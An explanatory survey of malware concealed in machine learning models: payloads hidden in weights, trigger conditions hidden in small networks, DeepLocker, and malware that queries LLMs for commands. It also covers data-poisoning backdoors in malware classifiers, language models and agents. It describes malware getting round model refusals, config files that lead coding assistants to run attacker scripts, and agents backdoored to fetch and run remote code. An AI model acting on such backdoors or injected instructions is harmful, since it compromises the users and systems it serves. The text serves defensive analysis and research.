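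Hiding a payload in a model's weights mainly helps an attacker deliver a large payload that doesn't resemble known malware or require a suspicious download. This matters most on a network that blocks unknown connections. But the attacker must already have a way to run code on the machine, and can often use it to do plenty of damage without a hidden payload. Odd-looking weights are worth reporting even if an analyst finds no code that could extract a payload, but without such code they are not a working attack.

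Static scanners can miss the extraction code, as they can any other code. Tan and colleagues wrote theirs to assemble a function from its parts during loading and to avoid the names scanners look for. VirusTotal and three scanners used on Hugging Face failed to flag it. A strict allowlist would presumably reject the file, since loading a model doesn't normally involve building new functions. Tan and colleagues recommend monitoring system calls at load time, as ModelShield does. This should work whether or not the payload came from the weights, but Ali and Case don't report testing it separately on hidden payloads.

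### Finding or destroying hidden bytes

Looking for the payload directly has worked poorly. Wang and colleagues showed on MobileNet that an analyst who already has the malware sample can find which layer contains it by comparing its bytes with those of the weights. Encrypting the payload would defeat this comparison. Wang and colleagues also measured entropy, a measure of how random data looks, and found that it sometimes rose and sometimes fell after embedding. Entropy helps only if the analyst knows the normal value for that model. Tan and colleagues found that a statistical test designed for payloads in low-order bits failed to detect MEASER even at the smallest setting.

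Destroying a payload is easier than finding it, because the defender doesn't have to know whether one exists. Several methods change the weights a little while keeping the model useful:

- Rounding the weights to fewer bits corrupts simple payloads. After Tan and colleagues rounded models to eight or four bits, nearly half of the bits in an ordinary low-order payload were wrong, which is about what random guessing would give. MaleficNet and MEASER payloads survived.
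- Fine-tuning has the same effect only if it changes the weights that hold the payload. With LoRA, a common method that Tan and colleagues applied to those weights, the simple payloads became unreadable. With P-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone, every payload survived intact.
- Overwriting low-order bits with random ones could not remove MEASER without making the model useless.
- Reordering the neurons moves every weight to a new position, so extraction code that expects fixed positions reads nonsense.

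Wood and Stringer tested reordering on TinyLlama, a small language model, with four kinds of payload hidden in three parts of the network. No payload was recoverable in any trial. An earlier reordering method left payloads in the word-embedding table intact and destroyed those in another part of the network in only 77% to 98% of trials. Wood and Stringer's method left the model's top choice for the next token unchanged about 98.7% of the time, a smaller change than 8-bit rounding causes. They did not test MEASER, but its extraction code also looks up weights by position, so reordering would probably defeat it.

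Changing the weights can disrupt a hidden payload only if it happens before any code in the file can run. Loading a pickle file to reorder its weights would run the extraction code first, while the payload is still intact. It is safer to convert the model to SafeTensors on an isolated machine, change the weights there and discard the original. Cleaning the weights also does not remove malicious code elsewhere in the program, which may not need the weights to work.

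### Signatures and bills of materials

A digital signature can show whether the file is the one its developer released, which none of these checks can do. The developer computes a hash of the model file, a value that changes if any byte of the file does, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is unchanged and that the holder of the secret key signed it. HiddenLayer's researchers advised developers to sign their models and use formats that can't run code. In *EvilModel 2.0*, Wang and colleagues proposed that programs load a model only if it matches a certificate from its supplier.

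Signing is a good defence against a distributor who swaps or edits the file. HiddenLayer described an attacker who breaks into a public repository and replaces a popular model with an altered copy. A user who checks the signature would notice the change. The false Qwen2 model would also have failed a check against the real developer's key. However, the user has to know which key to expect, because an attacker can create a key and use it to put a valid signature on a malicious file.

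Users also change models legitimately by rounding the weights, fine-tuning them or reordering the neurons, and the original signature then no longer matches the file. Whoever makes the change has to sign the new version, and its users have to trust that person as well as the original developer. Wood and Stringer point out that attackers can exploit this by presenting a malicious model as a fine-tuned or rounded version of a trusted one.

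A bill of materials records more of the history. *TAIBOM* (2025) traces the software bill of materials to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which formalised it in 2018 as an inventory of a program's components, their origins and their known vulnerabilities. Newer proposals add models and data to the inventory. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes listing descriptions of the training data and how the developer processed it, with hashes linking them to the exact model file and its settings. The raw data can stay private. An auditor can then check whether two products contain the same model, or whether the training data changed between versions.

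Such a record might have shown why CylancePROTECT's model favoured a game. It would still depend on the vendor's honesty, because a hash proves that a dataset hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the dataset was clean or that the list is complete.

A valid signature likewise shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signer may have included malicious code deliberately or signed a file that someone had already tampered with. The signature does not cover the host program unless the vendor signs that too. If a data supplier planted a backdoor in the model during training, the developer would sign the result without knowing about it.

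## Programs that hide a trigger condition or their instructions in a model

Even if a model file passes every check for hidden code, a malicious host program can use the model to decide whether to attack or what to do next. An analyst who reads the program finds a calculation where the condition or the instructions would normally be.

### Hiding a condition behind a hash

Malware often waits for a trigger, such as a date or a command from its operator. The check usually reveals the trigger, because a program that compares a message with the word "startkeylogger" has to contain that word. *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) presents a tool that removes the trigger value from the program.

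The tool looks for checks of the form "if *X* equals *c*, run this code". It replaces *c* with its cryptographic hash and encrypts the code with a key derived from *c*, so the finished program contains neither *c* nor the key. When the program runs, it hashes *X*, and if the result matches the stored hash, it derives the key from *X* and decrypts the code.

As with the gateway's hashed subject line, a solver can't recover the trigger, and static analysis now finds only encrypted bytes where the guarded code was. If an analyst forces the program past the check, it decrypts the code with the wrong key and usually crashes when it tries to run the result.

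In the early 1990s, the Cheeba virus used a hash to hide the name of a file it was looking for, and researchers later proposed deriving keys from a program's environment. Malware authors had to build these tricks into their programs by hand, whereas Sharif and colleagues' tool works on existing source code. They tested it on seven malicious Linux programs with 92 triggers, and it hid the code that 87 of them activated.

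The method works only for equality tests. Sharif and colleagues give the example of an attack that starts if the day of the month is between the 11th and the 19th. Hashing does not preserve the order of its inputs, so the program can't use a hash to check whether a number is above 11, and each day in the range would produce a different key. A programmer can replace a short range with a separate equality test for each value, but this is impractical for a condition like "*x* is above 16", which billions of values satisfy.

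### Replacing the condition with a small network

Ma and colleagues built a tool to hide comparisons as well. It trains a small neural network to give one answer when a condition holds and another when it doesn't, and the program calls the network instead of making the comparison. It trains the network on every value within 1,000 of the threshold and a sample of values further away, then checks the network against the original condition and starts again if it finds an error.

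Each network has one input and integer weights, and each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. This arithmetic looks more like ordinary code than the floating-point arithmetic most networks use. Ma and colleagues tried four shapes: one hidden layer of 10 neurons, one of 15, two layers with 7 and 8 neurons, and two layers with 8 neurons each.

Ma and colleagues tested tiny programs in which a single condition, such as "above 16" or "equal to 29", guards one instruction, and then replaced the condition with a neural network. KLEE, a tool that explores the paths through a program and generates an input for each, found both paths in the original programs but only one in the versions with a network. KLEE doesn't report why it misses a path, but they assume that its solver could not find an input that changed the network's output.

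The other tool, TEMU, follows one run of a compiled program and uses a solver to find an input that would take the same path. It found valid inputs for the original programs, which produced 733 constraints for the inequalities and 2,566 for the equality tests. With a network in place, the programs produced between 12,809 and 31,658 constraints, and TEMU returned no valid input.

These counts depend almost entirely on the network's shape. The 15-neuron network, for instance, produced 18,759 constraints for each of the four conditions it replaced. The growth therefore reflects how much arithmetic the solver had to handle, which is a poor measure of how hard the condition is to find.

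### Recovering the condition

Once an analyst has located one of these networks, its condition is easy to find. Ma and colleagues concede that binary search reveals an inequality. The analyst tests the middle of the range, discards half of the values based on the network's output, and repeats, so finding a threshold on a 32-bit number takes about 32 queries. Binary search doesn't work on an equality test, but there are at most 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, and a computer that evaluates the network a million times a second can try them all in about 72 minutes.

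An analyst who can read the weights needs far fewer queries. If the network has only one input, *x*, each neuron in the first hidden layer changes its output at a single value of *x*. For example, a neuron with weight 2 and bias −33 switches between 16 and 17. The rest of the network depends only on these neurons, so a layer of 15 divides the number line into at most 16 intervals. As with the cells of the toy forest, testing one value from each interval recovers the whole condition, even an equality test, if the arithmetic doesn't overflow.

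Current neural network verification tools would very probably solve networks of this size too. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that translates a network into an ordinary program, with a branch for whether each neuron is on or off, and runs concolic testing on it. Even without the shortcut above, 15 neurons have only 32,768 on/off combinations. KLEE and TEMU's failure shows that general-purpose tools handled this arithmetic badly at the time, but it is not good evidence that the conditions were hard to recover.

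Ma and colleagues rely mostly on making the networks hard to locate. Their program builds each network's weights in memory shortly before using them and then overwrites them with the next network's weights. An analyst who watches the program run can still copy each network when the program calls it, but has to reach every call first, which takes time if there are hundreds. Replacing as many branches as possible in five standard benchmarks increased run time by about 2% to 20%.

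Some programs that hide a trigger condition in a model leave the code behind the condition unencrypted, unlike the scheme of Sharif and colleagues, so an analyst can read that code without knowing the trigger. Bailey and Nicholas describe Malverse, a tool that finds the return values that lead to hidden behaviour and patches the malware to supply them. The same approach should work on a network that answers only yes or no, because the analyst can treat the answer as an unknown without reasoning about the weights.

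### DeepLocker

In 2018 IBM announced DeepLocker, a proof of concept that combines a neural network with encryption. IBM's researchers hid the WannaCry ransomware in a video-conferencing application, which passed camera images to a network trained to recognise one person's face. The application worked normally for everyone else, but when that person sat in front of the camera, the network's output supplied the key that decrypted and released the ransomware.

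IBM claims that an analyst who has the model would find it extremely difficult to work out what class of target it detects (such as faces or another visual clue), which particular target releases the payload, and what the payload does. The class is the easiest of the three to discover because the host program has to collect the input. An analyst can see that the program reads the camera, and any code that crops faces narrows the possibilities further. IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), the abstract of a conference talk, also lists sound, location and features of the computer as possible triggers, and a program has to use recognisable system functions to collect these.

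IBM credits the network's "black-box" nature with concealing the trigger, but the payload depends on encryption for its protection. If the network only answered yes or no, an analyst could change the answer to yes and run the ransomware. Because the program needs the correct key to decrypt the payload, forcing the branch produces nonsense, as it does with Sharif and colleagues' method. If the network returned a score, an analyst could also adjust an image step by step to raise it, but an analyst can't tell from a wrong key how similar the face was to the target's.

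A network lets a program recognise something that never looks exactly the same twice. Two photographs of one person have different hashes, so Sharif and colleagues' method can't use a face as a trigger. A network can, because it can map both photographs to the same output.

### Counting the plausible targets

An analyst who can run the program's calculation can try every input that might plausibly be the trigger, however strong the cipher is. Sharif and colleagues express the time this takes as the number of possible inputs multiplied by the time to test one. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds one bit of protection, so a million candidates give about 20 bits, even if the cipher has a 256-bit key.

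The table assumes a million tests a second for text and numbers and 100 a second for faces, which take longer because each face has to go through the network. Graphics processors can run simple hash tests more than a thousand times faster.

| Trigger | Candidates | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date within ten years | about 3,650 | 12 | less than a second |
| A face among a million people | 1 million | 20 | under 3 hours |
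| A 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 32 | 72 minutes |
| The face of anyone alive | about 8 billion | 33 | 2.5 years |
| Ten lower-case letters | 26<sup>10</sup> | 47 | 4.5 years |
| Ten letters (either case) or digits | 62<sup>10</sup> | 60 | 27,000 years |

Sharif and colleagues suggest that analysis tools narrow the candidate trigger values by tracing the tested variable back to its source. If the variable comes from the system clock, for example, the tool needs to try only valid dates. They also note that converting a short number into a longer one before hashing it doesn't enlarge the search, because the number of starting values stays the same. For the same reason, a neural network that derives a key from camera input adds no candidates.

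If the trigger is a face, the analyst needs photographs of the candidates. A targeted attack often narrows the list, since malware sent only to one company probably targets somebody who works there. One wrong bit in the key makes the payload useless, so the program must round the network's output coarsely enough that different photographs of the target give the same key. If the rounded output has only a million possible values, the analyst can try them all without any photographs.

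The weights might also reveal the target. If the attacker trained the network to respond to one person, its last layer may contain information about that person's features. A general face-recognition network doesn't have this weakness, because it converts any face into numbers and contains nothing specific to the target.

An attacker can make the search much harder by combining triggers, for example a face, a location and a long string that exists only on the target's computer. If an analyst can't guess the string, they may not be able to recover the payload until the malware reaches that computer. In that case, Sharif and colleagues recommend recording the program's surroundings as well as the program, because the network traffic or the computer's state may contain the missing input.

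### What an analyst can still see

Even if an analyst cannot recover the key, the host program still shows some signs. It reads a sensor, passes the result to a model, derives a key from the model's output, and tries to decrypt a block of random-looking data that it holds. The first two steps prove little, because a video-conferencing application may well pass camera images to a model that blurs the background. Few ordinary programs have any reason to derive a decryption key from an image model's output, and an analyst can look for this by following the output through the code.

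This is enough to justify refusing to install the program, but it doesn't reveal what the payload does or whom the attacker was targeting, both of which matter to an investigator.

Once released, the payload has to act like any other malware, so security software that monitors behaviour has a chance to stop it. IBM suggests comparing how an application behaves across many users' devices and flagging unexpected actions. This would help most after the first release, but the attacker might want only one.

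IBM wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet seen malware of this kind in use, but that it would not be surprised if somebody were already using it. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed public example of malware that runs its own model on victims' machines. Such malware could exist undetected, because it does nothing to attract attention if it never reaches its target. But attackers also have little need for a neural network, because a hash of a computer's name can identify a target more simply and reliably.

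### Malware that gets its instructions from a language model

Attackers have more often used models that run on someone else's server. Their programs leave out some of the attack's commands or decisions and instead contain a prompt, a written request to a large language model. The model supplies the missing parts while the program runs.

| Program | What the model supplies | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
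| LAMEHUG, also called PROMPTSTEAL | Windows commands that collect system details and documents | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for more passwords and access keys | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Research prototype |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts another program | Probably a proof of concept |
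| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes on an Android phone | No apps containing it on Google Play as of May 2026 |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A choice from a fixed list of actions | None confirmed |
| VOLTA-AUTODOXER | A ranking of the stolen data by value | Unclear |

LAMEHUG is the clearest case of this technique being used in a real attack. Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported it in July 2025, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. The program was disguised as an image generator, but in the background it sent prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model hosted by Hugging Face, and ran the commands the model returned without checking them.

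The same Google report found PROMPTFLUX still in development. It contained a function to replace its own code with a version rewritten by Google's Gemini model, but its developer had disabled that function, and the program could not yet compromise a device. PromptLock was a prototype by researchers at New York University. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the security company ESET had first mistaken it for an active threat.

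The 2026 cases use the model for different tasks. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with an action and its coordinates, which the malware turns into a simulated touch (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). VOLTA-AUTODOXER has its own code for stealing passwords and payment cards. It then sends a model a file about the victim and requests a list of the victim's assets, ranked by how easily a criminal could turn them into money. Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) reports that the malware tries Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first and moves on to two other models if the reply looks like a refusal. The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?* notes that it is unclear whether anyone has used it.

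### What static analysis can still establish

If a program runs any text the model returns, an analyst can't list the program's possible actions from its file, but the prompts partly show what it is meant to do. LAMEHUG's plain-English prompts request commands that gather information about the computer and copy office documents, so its purpose is easier to read than it would be in compiled code. If the model is still available, an analyst can also send it the same prompts to see typical replies. PROMPTFLUX requested the latest version of a Gemini model instead of a fixed one, so a test months later might produce different code.

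Prompts can also look innocent. HONESTCUE prompts a model for a short program that downloads and runs a file, as many legitimate installers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that people would be unlikely to consider such a prompt malicious without its context. HONESTCUE compiles the model's reply in memory and leaves no copy on disk, so an analyst has to capture the reply from the network or memory.

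CLOSEDQUORUM is easier to analyse because it limits the models' choices. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the program, which Cisco's Talos security team found. It sends requests to up to four commercial models and carries out the action that gets the most votes. The options include stealing passwords, inserting code into another process and making the malware survive a restart. The program contains the code for every option, so static analysis reveals everything it can do, and only the order and timing depend on the models. The copy that Fetterman examined had placeholders instead of working access keys, so Talos never saw the whole system run.

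### Searching for prompts, keys and calls

A program that uses a hosted model usually needs a prompt, the service's address and an access key, and analysts search for all three. OffSeq's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* summarises a study that found new samples, including a program called MalTerminal, by searching for embedded keys and the typical structure of prompts. Cisco Talos built a similar search tool, CAIRN, which uses information about files and doesn't download or run them. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes CAIRN's three levels: AI-related text somewhere in the file, a combination of signs suggesting a working connection to a model, and a confirmed malware family.

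Arctic Wolf, a security company, found code for calling a model at run time in roughly 8% of the malware samples it studied, and access keys in about 7%. Most of these programs used the model for simple tasks such as choosing names or writing messages. The figures come from Arctic Wolf's own collection and may not hold for malware in general.

Keys also help defenders because a provider can cancel them. Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. PROMPTSPY's developers had planned for this, and can send the malware new keys without reinstalling it. LAMEHUG may be harder to counter because it uses an open model, and anybody can host a copy. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google is watching this closely.

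Blocking model providers' addresses is impractical where employees also use their services. SC Media's *First 'autonomous AI C2 implant' uses panel of models to vote* reports Talos's advice to look for combinations of behaviour, such as an unfamiliar Windows program that calls a model provider, or similar requests to several models within a short time. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes malware that disguises ordinary communication with its operator as calls to a language model. It could be recognised because its requests lacked fields that a real call needs, such as the model's name.

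Malware that uses a hosted model to sort documents has to send them to the provider. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), Raz, Putrevu and colleagues propose placing decoy documents with invisible identifiers among an organisation's files, so that the provider can recognise a decoy and block the request before the model reads it. In their test against a ransomware program like PromptLock, this stopped the attack before it encrypted anything. The defence depends on providers agreeing to check for the identifiers, and an attacker could switch to one that doesn't.

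### When the model is on the victim's machine

A local model needs no access key and makes no calls that network monitoring could detect. No provider can refuse a request, cancel an account or look for decoy documents. However, the malware has to store and run the model on the victim's computer, which leaves evidence there. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct has about 32 billion weights, which take up about 16 GB even at four bits each, while CLOSEDQUORUM's entire program is 16.4 MB. A smaller model would be easier to hide, but would probably write less reliable commands.

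Having the model available for testing also helps the analyst, who can disconnect the machine, fix the random choices the model makes when generating text, and get the same output each time they run a prompt. The provider of a hosted model may have changed or withdrawn it by the time the investigation starts.

Some malware avoids the size problem by using AI tools that the victim has already installed. QUIETVAULT searches for passwords and keys with the victim's command-line assistants, so any calls to a provider come from a program the victim normally uses. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the criminal group UNC6780 has planted configuration files that lead coding assistants to run its scripts. The group also put text in its code to make language-model scanners fail or skip the malicious part. In these cases, the analyst has to examine the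 assistant's configuration files and its record of past requests, because the model and the program that runs it are both legitimate.

Attackers who use their own local model could also leave out the prompt by training the model to produce harmful commands in response to an ordinary-looking input. A search for suspicious text would then find nothing, and the analyst would have to find the behaviour in the model itself.

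## Backdoors trained or edited into a model

In the cases so far, the analyst had a lead outside the learned function, such as an import instruction in the model file, a suspicious branch or a prompt. A backdoor in the learned function leaves no such lead. With such a backdoor, the mail gateway would deliver any malware containing a certain byte pattern, and its model would still pass every ordinary test.

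### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Suppose the gateway's model classifies 9,700 of 10,000 ordinary files correctly, a clean accuracy of 97%. The attacker adds the byte pattern to 1,000 malicious files and the gateway delivers 990 of them, a success rate of 99%. An analyst can measure clean accuracy with any good set of test files, but measuring the success rate requires the trigger, which normally only the attacker knows. The toy network with the thin triangle follows the intended rule on every file outside the triangle and passes every file inside it, so it scores 100% on both measures.

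Both numbers need a baseline from an honestly trained model. If such a model would score 97.2%, a drop to 97% looks like chance. It would also deliver some of the altered malware, and those files don't count as evidence of a backdoor. In one experiment described below, a model with no backdoor gave the attacker's chosen answer 25% of the time.

Some researchers also measure near-trigger accuracy, how often the model behaves normally on inputs whose pattern is similar but not identical to the trigger. If the gateway also passed malware whose pattern differed from the trigger by a few bytes, testers would be more likely to find the backdoor by accident.

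### Four ways in

A data supplier can add poisoned examples chosen to teach the model the wrong response to the trigger. The supplier doesn't see the training or the finished model, and often doesn't control the labels.

A dishonest trainer can change the data, the training procedure or the weights, as long as the model still passes the buyer's tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, for one kind of model and under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient test can tell the backdoored version from an honestly trained one.

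Many developers start from a base model that somebody else trained and retrain it for their own task. A backdoor in the base model can survive retraining, so one poisoned model may affect many products whose developers did nothing wrong.

Someone with write access to a finished model, such as a distributor, an employee or an intruder, can insert a backdoor by editing its weights. This requires little or no training data.

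### The first demonstrations

Two university teams published the founding results in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who sends a network's architecture and training data to an outside trainer. The user accepts the finished network if it is accurate enough on test images the trainer hasn't seen. Because the user has fixed the architecture, the trainer can't attach a second network to detect the trigger, so a single network has to both classify images and detect the trigger.

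Gu and colleagues first tested a backdoor on handwritten digit recognition. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in normal images. They added marked images with wrong labels to the training data and trained 90 networks, one for each way of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some networks it fell slightly. With the pixel present, every network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9% of the time. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set, a share that is easy for a trainer to arrange but large for an outside data supplier to contribute.

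They then trained networks on 8,612 photographs of American road signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when the trigger, a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, was present.

| Sticker | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs taken for speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
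| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages would pass most acceptance tests. But the network with the bomb trigger was 12 points less accurate on speed-limit signs, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

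Gu and colleagues' last experiment tested a poisoned base model. A user retrained the last three layers of the American network on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than one built from an unpoisoned base, but only 61.6% on images with the trigger. The effect was weaker because the trigger now caused extra mistakes instead of one chosen answer. They had noticed groups of neurons in the American network that became active only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied those neurons' incoming weights by 20 before passing the network on, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, and clean accuracy fell to 68.3%.

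Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, studied backdoors in a network that a company buys from a vendor. The network's job was to read handwritten digits, and the trigger was any 4 printed in a computer font, a category of input the buyer would never think to test. They added 864 printed fours to 60,000 handwritten training images and trained ten networks, each with a different planted answer for the printed fours. On average, the networks gave the planted answer for 99.2% of printed fours. Their accuracy on handwritten digits averaged 97.77%, against 97.97% for a network without the backdoor.

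Retraining worked better against this backdoor than against the one in the road-sign model. After Liu, Xie and Srivastava continued training on 12,000 clean images, the printed fours set off the backdoor only 5.9% of the time, and accuracy fell by about two points. The difference probably arose because Gu and colleagues' user did not retrain the early layers, which recognised the sticker.

### Poisoned support vector machines

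The best-known attack on the training of support vector machines is older and aims instead to increase the machine's errors. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes how an attacker can start with one training example and change it step by step in the direction that most increases errors on a separate set of data. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single such example raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker needs full knowledge of the training data and the algorithm.

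*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes a poisoning attack meant to make the model misclassify as many inputs as possible. It assumes that the attacker doesn't alter the inputs afterwards, so there is no trigger and the attack is not a backdoor. The attack lowers clean accuracy, so the owner of a gateway poisoned this way would notice it losing invoices and delivering malware.

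A support vector machine can contain a backdoor. In a linear machine, the trigger would be one or more features with strongly negative weights, much like the address of Google's app store in the model trained on Drebin's features. In a kernel machine, the backdoor would be a group of support vectors labelled harmless in a region where files are malicious, and it would be much harder to find.

### Forests and boosted trees

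Attackers can also plant backdoors in tree models, either through the training data or by editing the saved trees. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a tool that can do both. It embeds a rule such as "if these features fall in this range, give this answer" in a decision tree or random forest. It can also extract such a rule from a tree model.

*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes updating a clean boosted-tree model with training data that contained a trigger, which raised the attack's success rate on triggered inputs to 100%. Removing the influence of the poisoned data brought the rate back down to the clean model's level, without training a new model. This repair only works if the owner knows which examples were poisoned.

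*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024) compares boosted trees with a neural network on insurance data, where attacks were harder. Pushing one particular case below the model's decision threshold took more than 200 added copies of that case in most tests, though 40 were enough in one test on the neural network. When the attacker varied the copies to make them less noticeable, the boosted trees barely changed, and only one attack on the neural network succeeded. This is some evidence that trees are more resistant to subtle poisoning, but it comes from a single application, and the 100% figure above suggests the opposite.

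The structure of tree models helps the analyst somewhat. A random forest decides by majority vote, so a backdoor has to change enough trees to alter the result, which leaves traces in many places. In a boosted model, a single leaf with an extreme value could outweigh all the other trees, but an analyst can find it by listing the leaf values. An attacker can avoid both signs by spreading small changes over many trees. In a model with 500 trees, like the one Joyce and colleagues trained, those changes would look much like the results of ordinary training.

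### Poisoned malware detectors

The attack that matters most to the gateway is on the malware detector. Companies that train these detectors collect many of their files from services where anyone can upload. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied what an attacker could do with only this access and no control over the labels.

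The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain the trigger. The company labels them harmless, and the model learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. It then gives a lower score to malware that contains the trigger. Auditing the labels would not reveal the attack because they are all correct.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues used explanation methods to choose features and values that would make an effective trigger, so techniques that help analysts understand a detector also help attackers. The attacks were effective against several kinds of model and on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps. The researchers also built a tool that adds the trigger to a Windows program without breaking it. The defences they tried did not fully stop the attacks, especially when the poisoned files resembled ordinary ones.

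The result would look like CylancePROTECT's preference for text from a game, which probably arose by accident.

Poisoning works on all of the simpler model families, and the detector attacks did not depend on the type of model, so these results do not show that the simpler families are safer. Simpler models do offer a better chance of finding the backdoor afterwards, but that advantage shrinks as the models grow.

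### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Developers train a large language model in two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page could supply some of it. Post-training uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model pretrained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, which would be hard for an outsider to place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with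 between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest models, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, roughly 600 times less than the 0.1% in earlier work. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in post-training. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

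Anthropic describes these results as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

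### Poisoned agents

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are language models whose output can run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it, so the attacker could change the script at any time. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training.

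One trigger was a string of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on the targeted company's computers. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest, 4-billion-parameter model, and the unusual string succeeded on 10.5%.

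In both figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An agent with only an 8% chance per attempt would score about 93% if the attempts were independent. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure suits an agent that encounters the trigger many times, which is reasonable, but the figures are not comparable with the single-attempt rates in other studies.

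With the path trigger, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Nobody has tested whether this trend continues in models of commercial size. Tests without a trigger did not expose the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for unpoisoned models, and on prompts without a trigger the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

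The number of poisoned documents mattered far more here than in the gibberish experiment. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the pretraining text contained roughly 500,000 of them. With 2,500 and the unusual string, the success rate over 32 attempts was 1.4%, from a single training run. So the figure of 250 should not be applied to backdoors that make an agent run commands, although even 1.4% could matter for a widely used agent.

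Hu and colleagues also found that ordinary prose stating the false rule worked much better than sample conversations showing the behaviour. With the path trigger, the conversations achieved only 3.2%. The poisoned documents can therefore look like routine technical notes, which makes them harder to filter out of the training text.

### Triggers that are not words

Some backdoor triggers involve no particular text, so an analyst who looks for strange text in the input will miss them. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich et al., 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model has to track the order of its tokens, so information about length is available inside the network, and training can attach a behaviour to it.

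Wen and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning data. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, 90 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of about 91%, and the rate approached 100% with more examples. An unpoisoned model scored 25% on the same measure because the attacker's answer was one of the ordinary topics. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, clean accuracy fell only from 91.68% to 91.01%, but it fell by about 5.6 points on a harder test of general knowledge.

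Researchers tested what the model was responding to by changing only the position numbers attached to the tokens in inputs too short to set off the backdoor. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate at which the model gave the attacker's answer from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Adding blank tokens that the model ignores had no effect. Inputs a little shorter than the chosen length sometimes set off the backdoor too.

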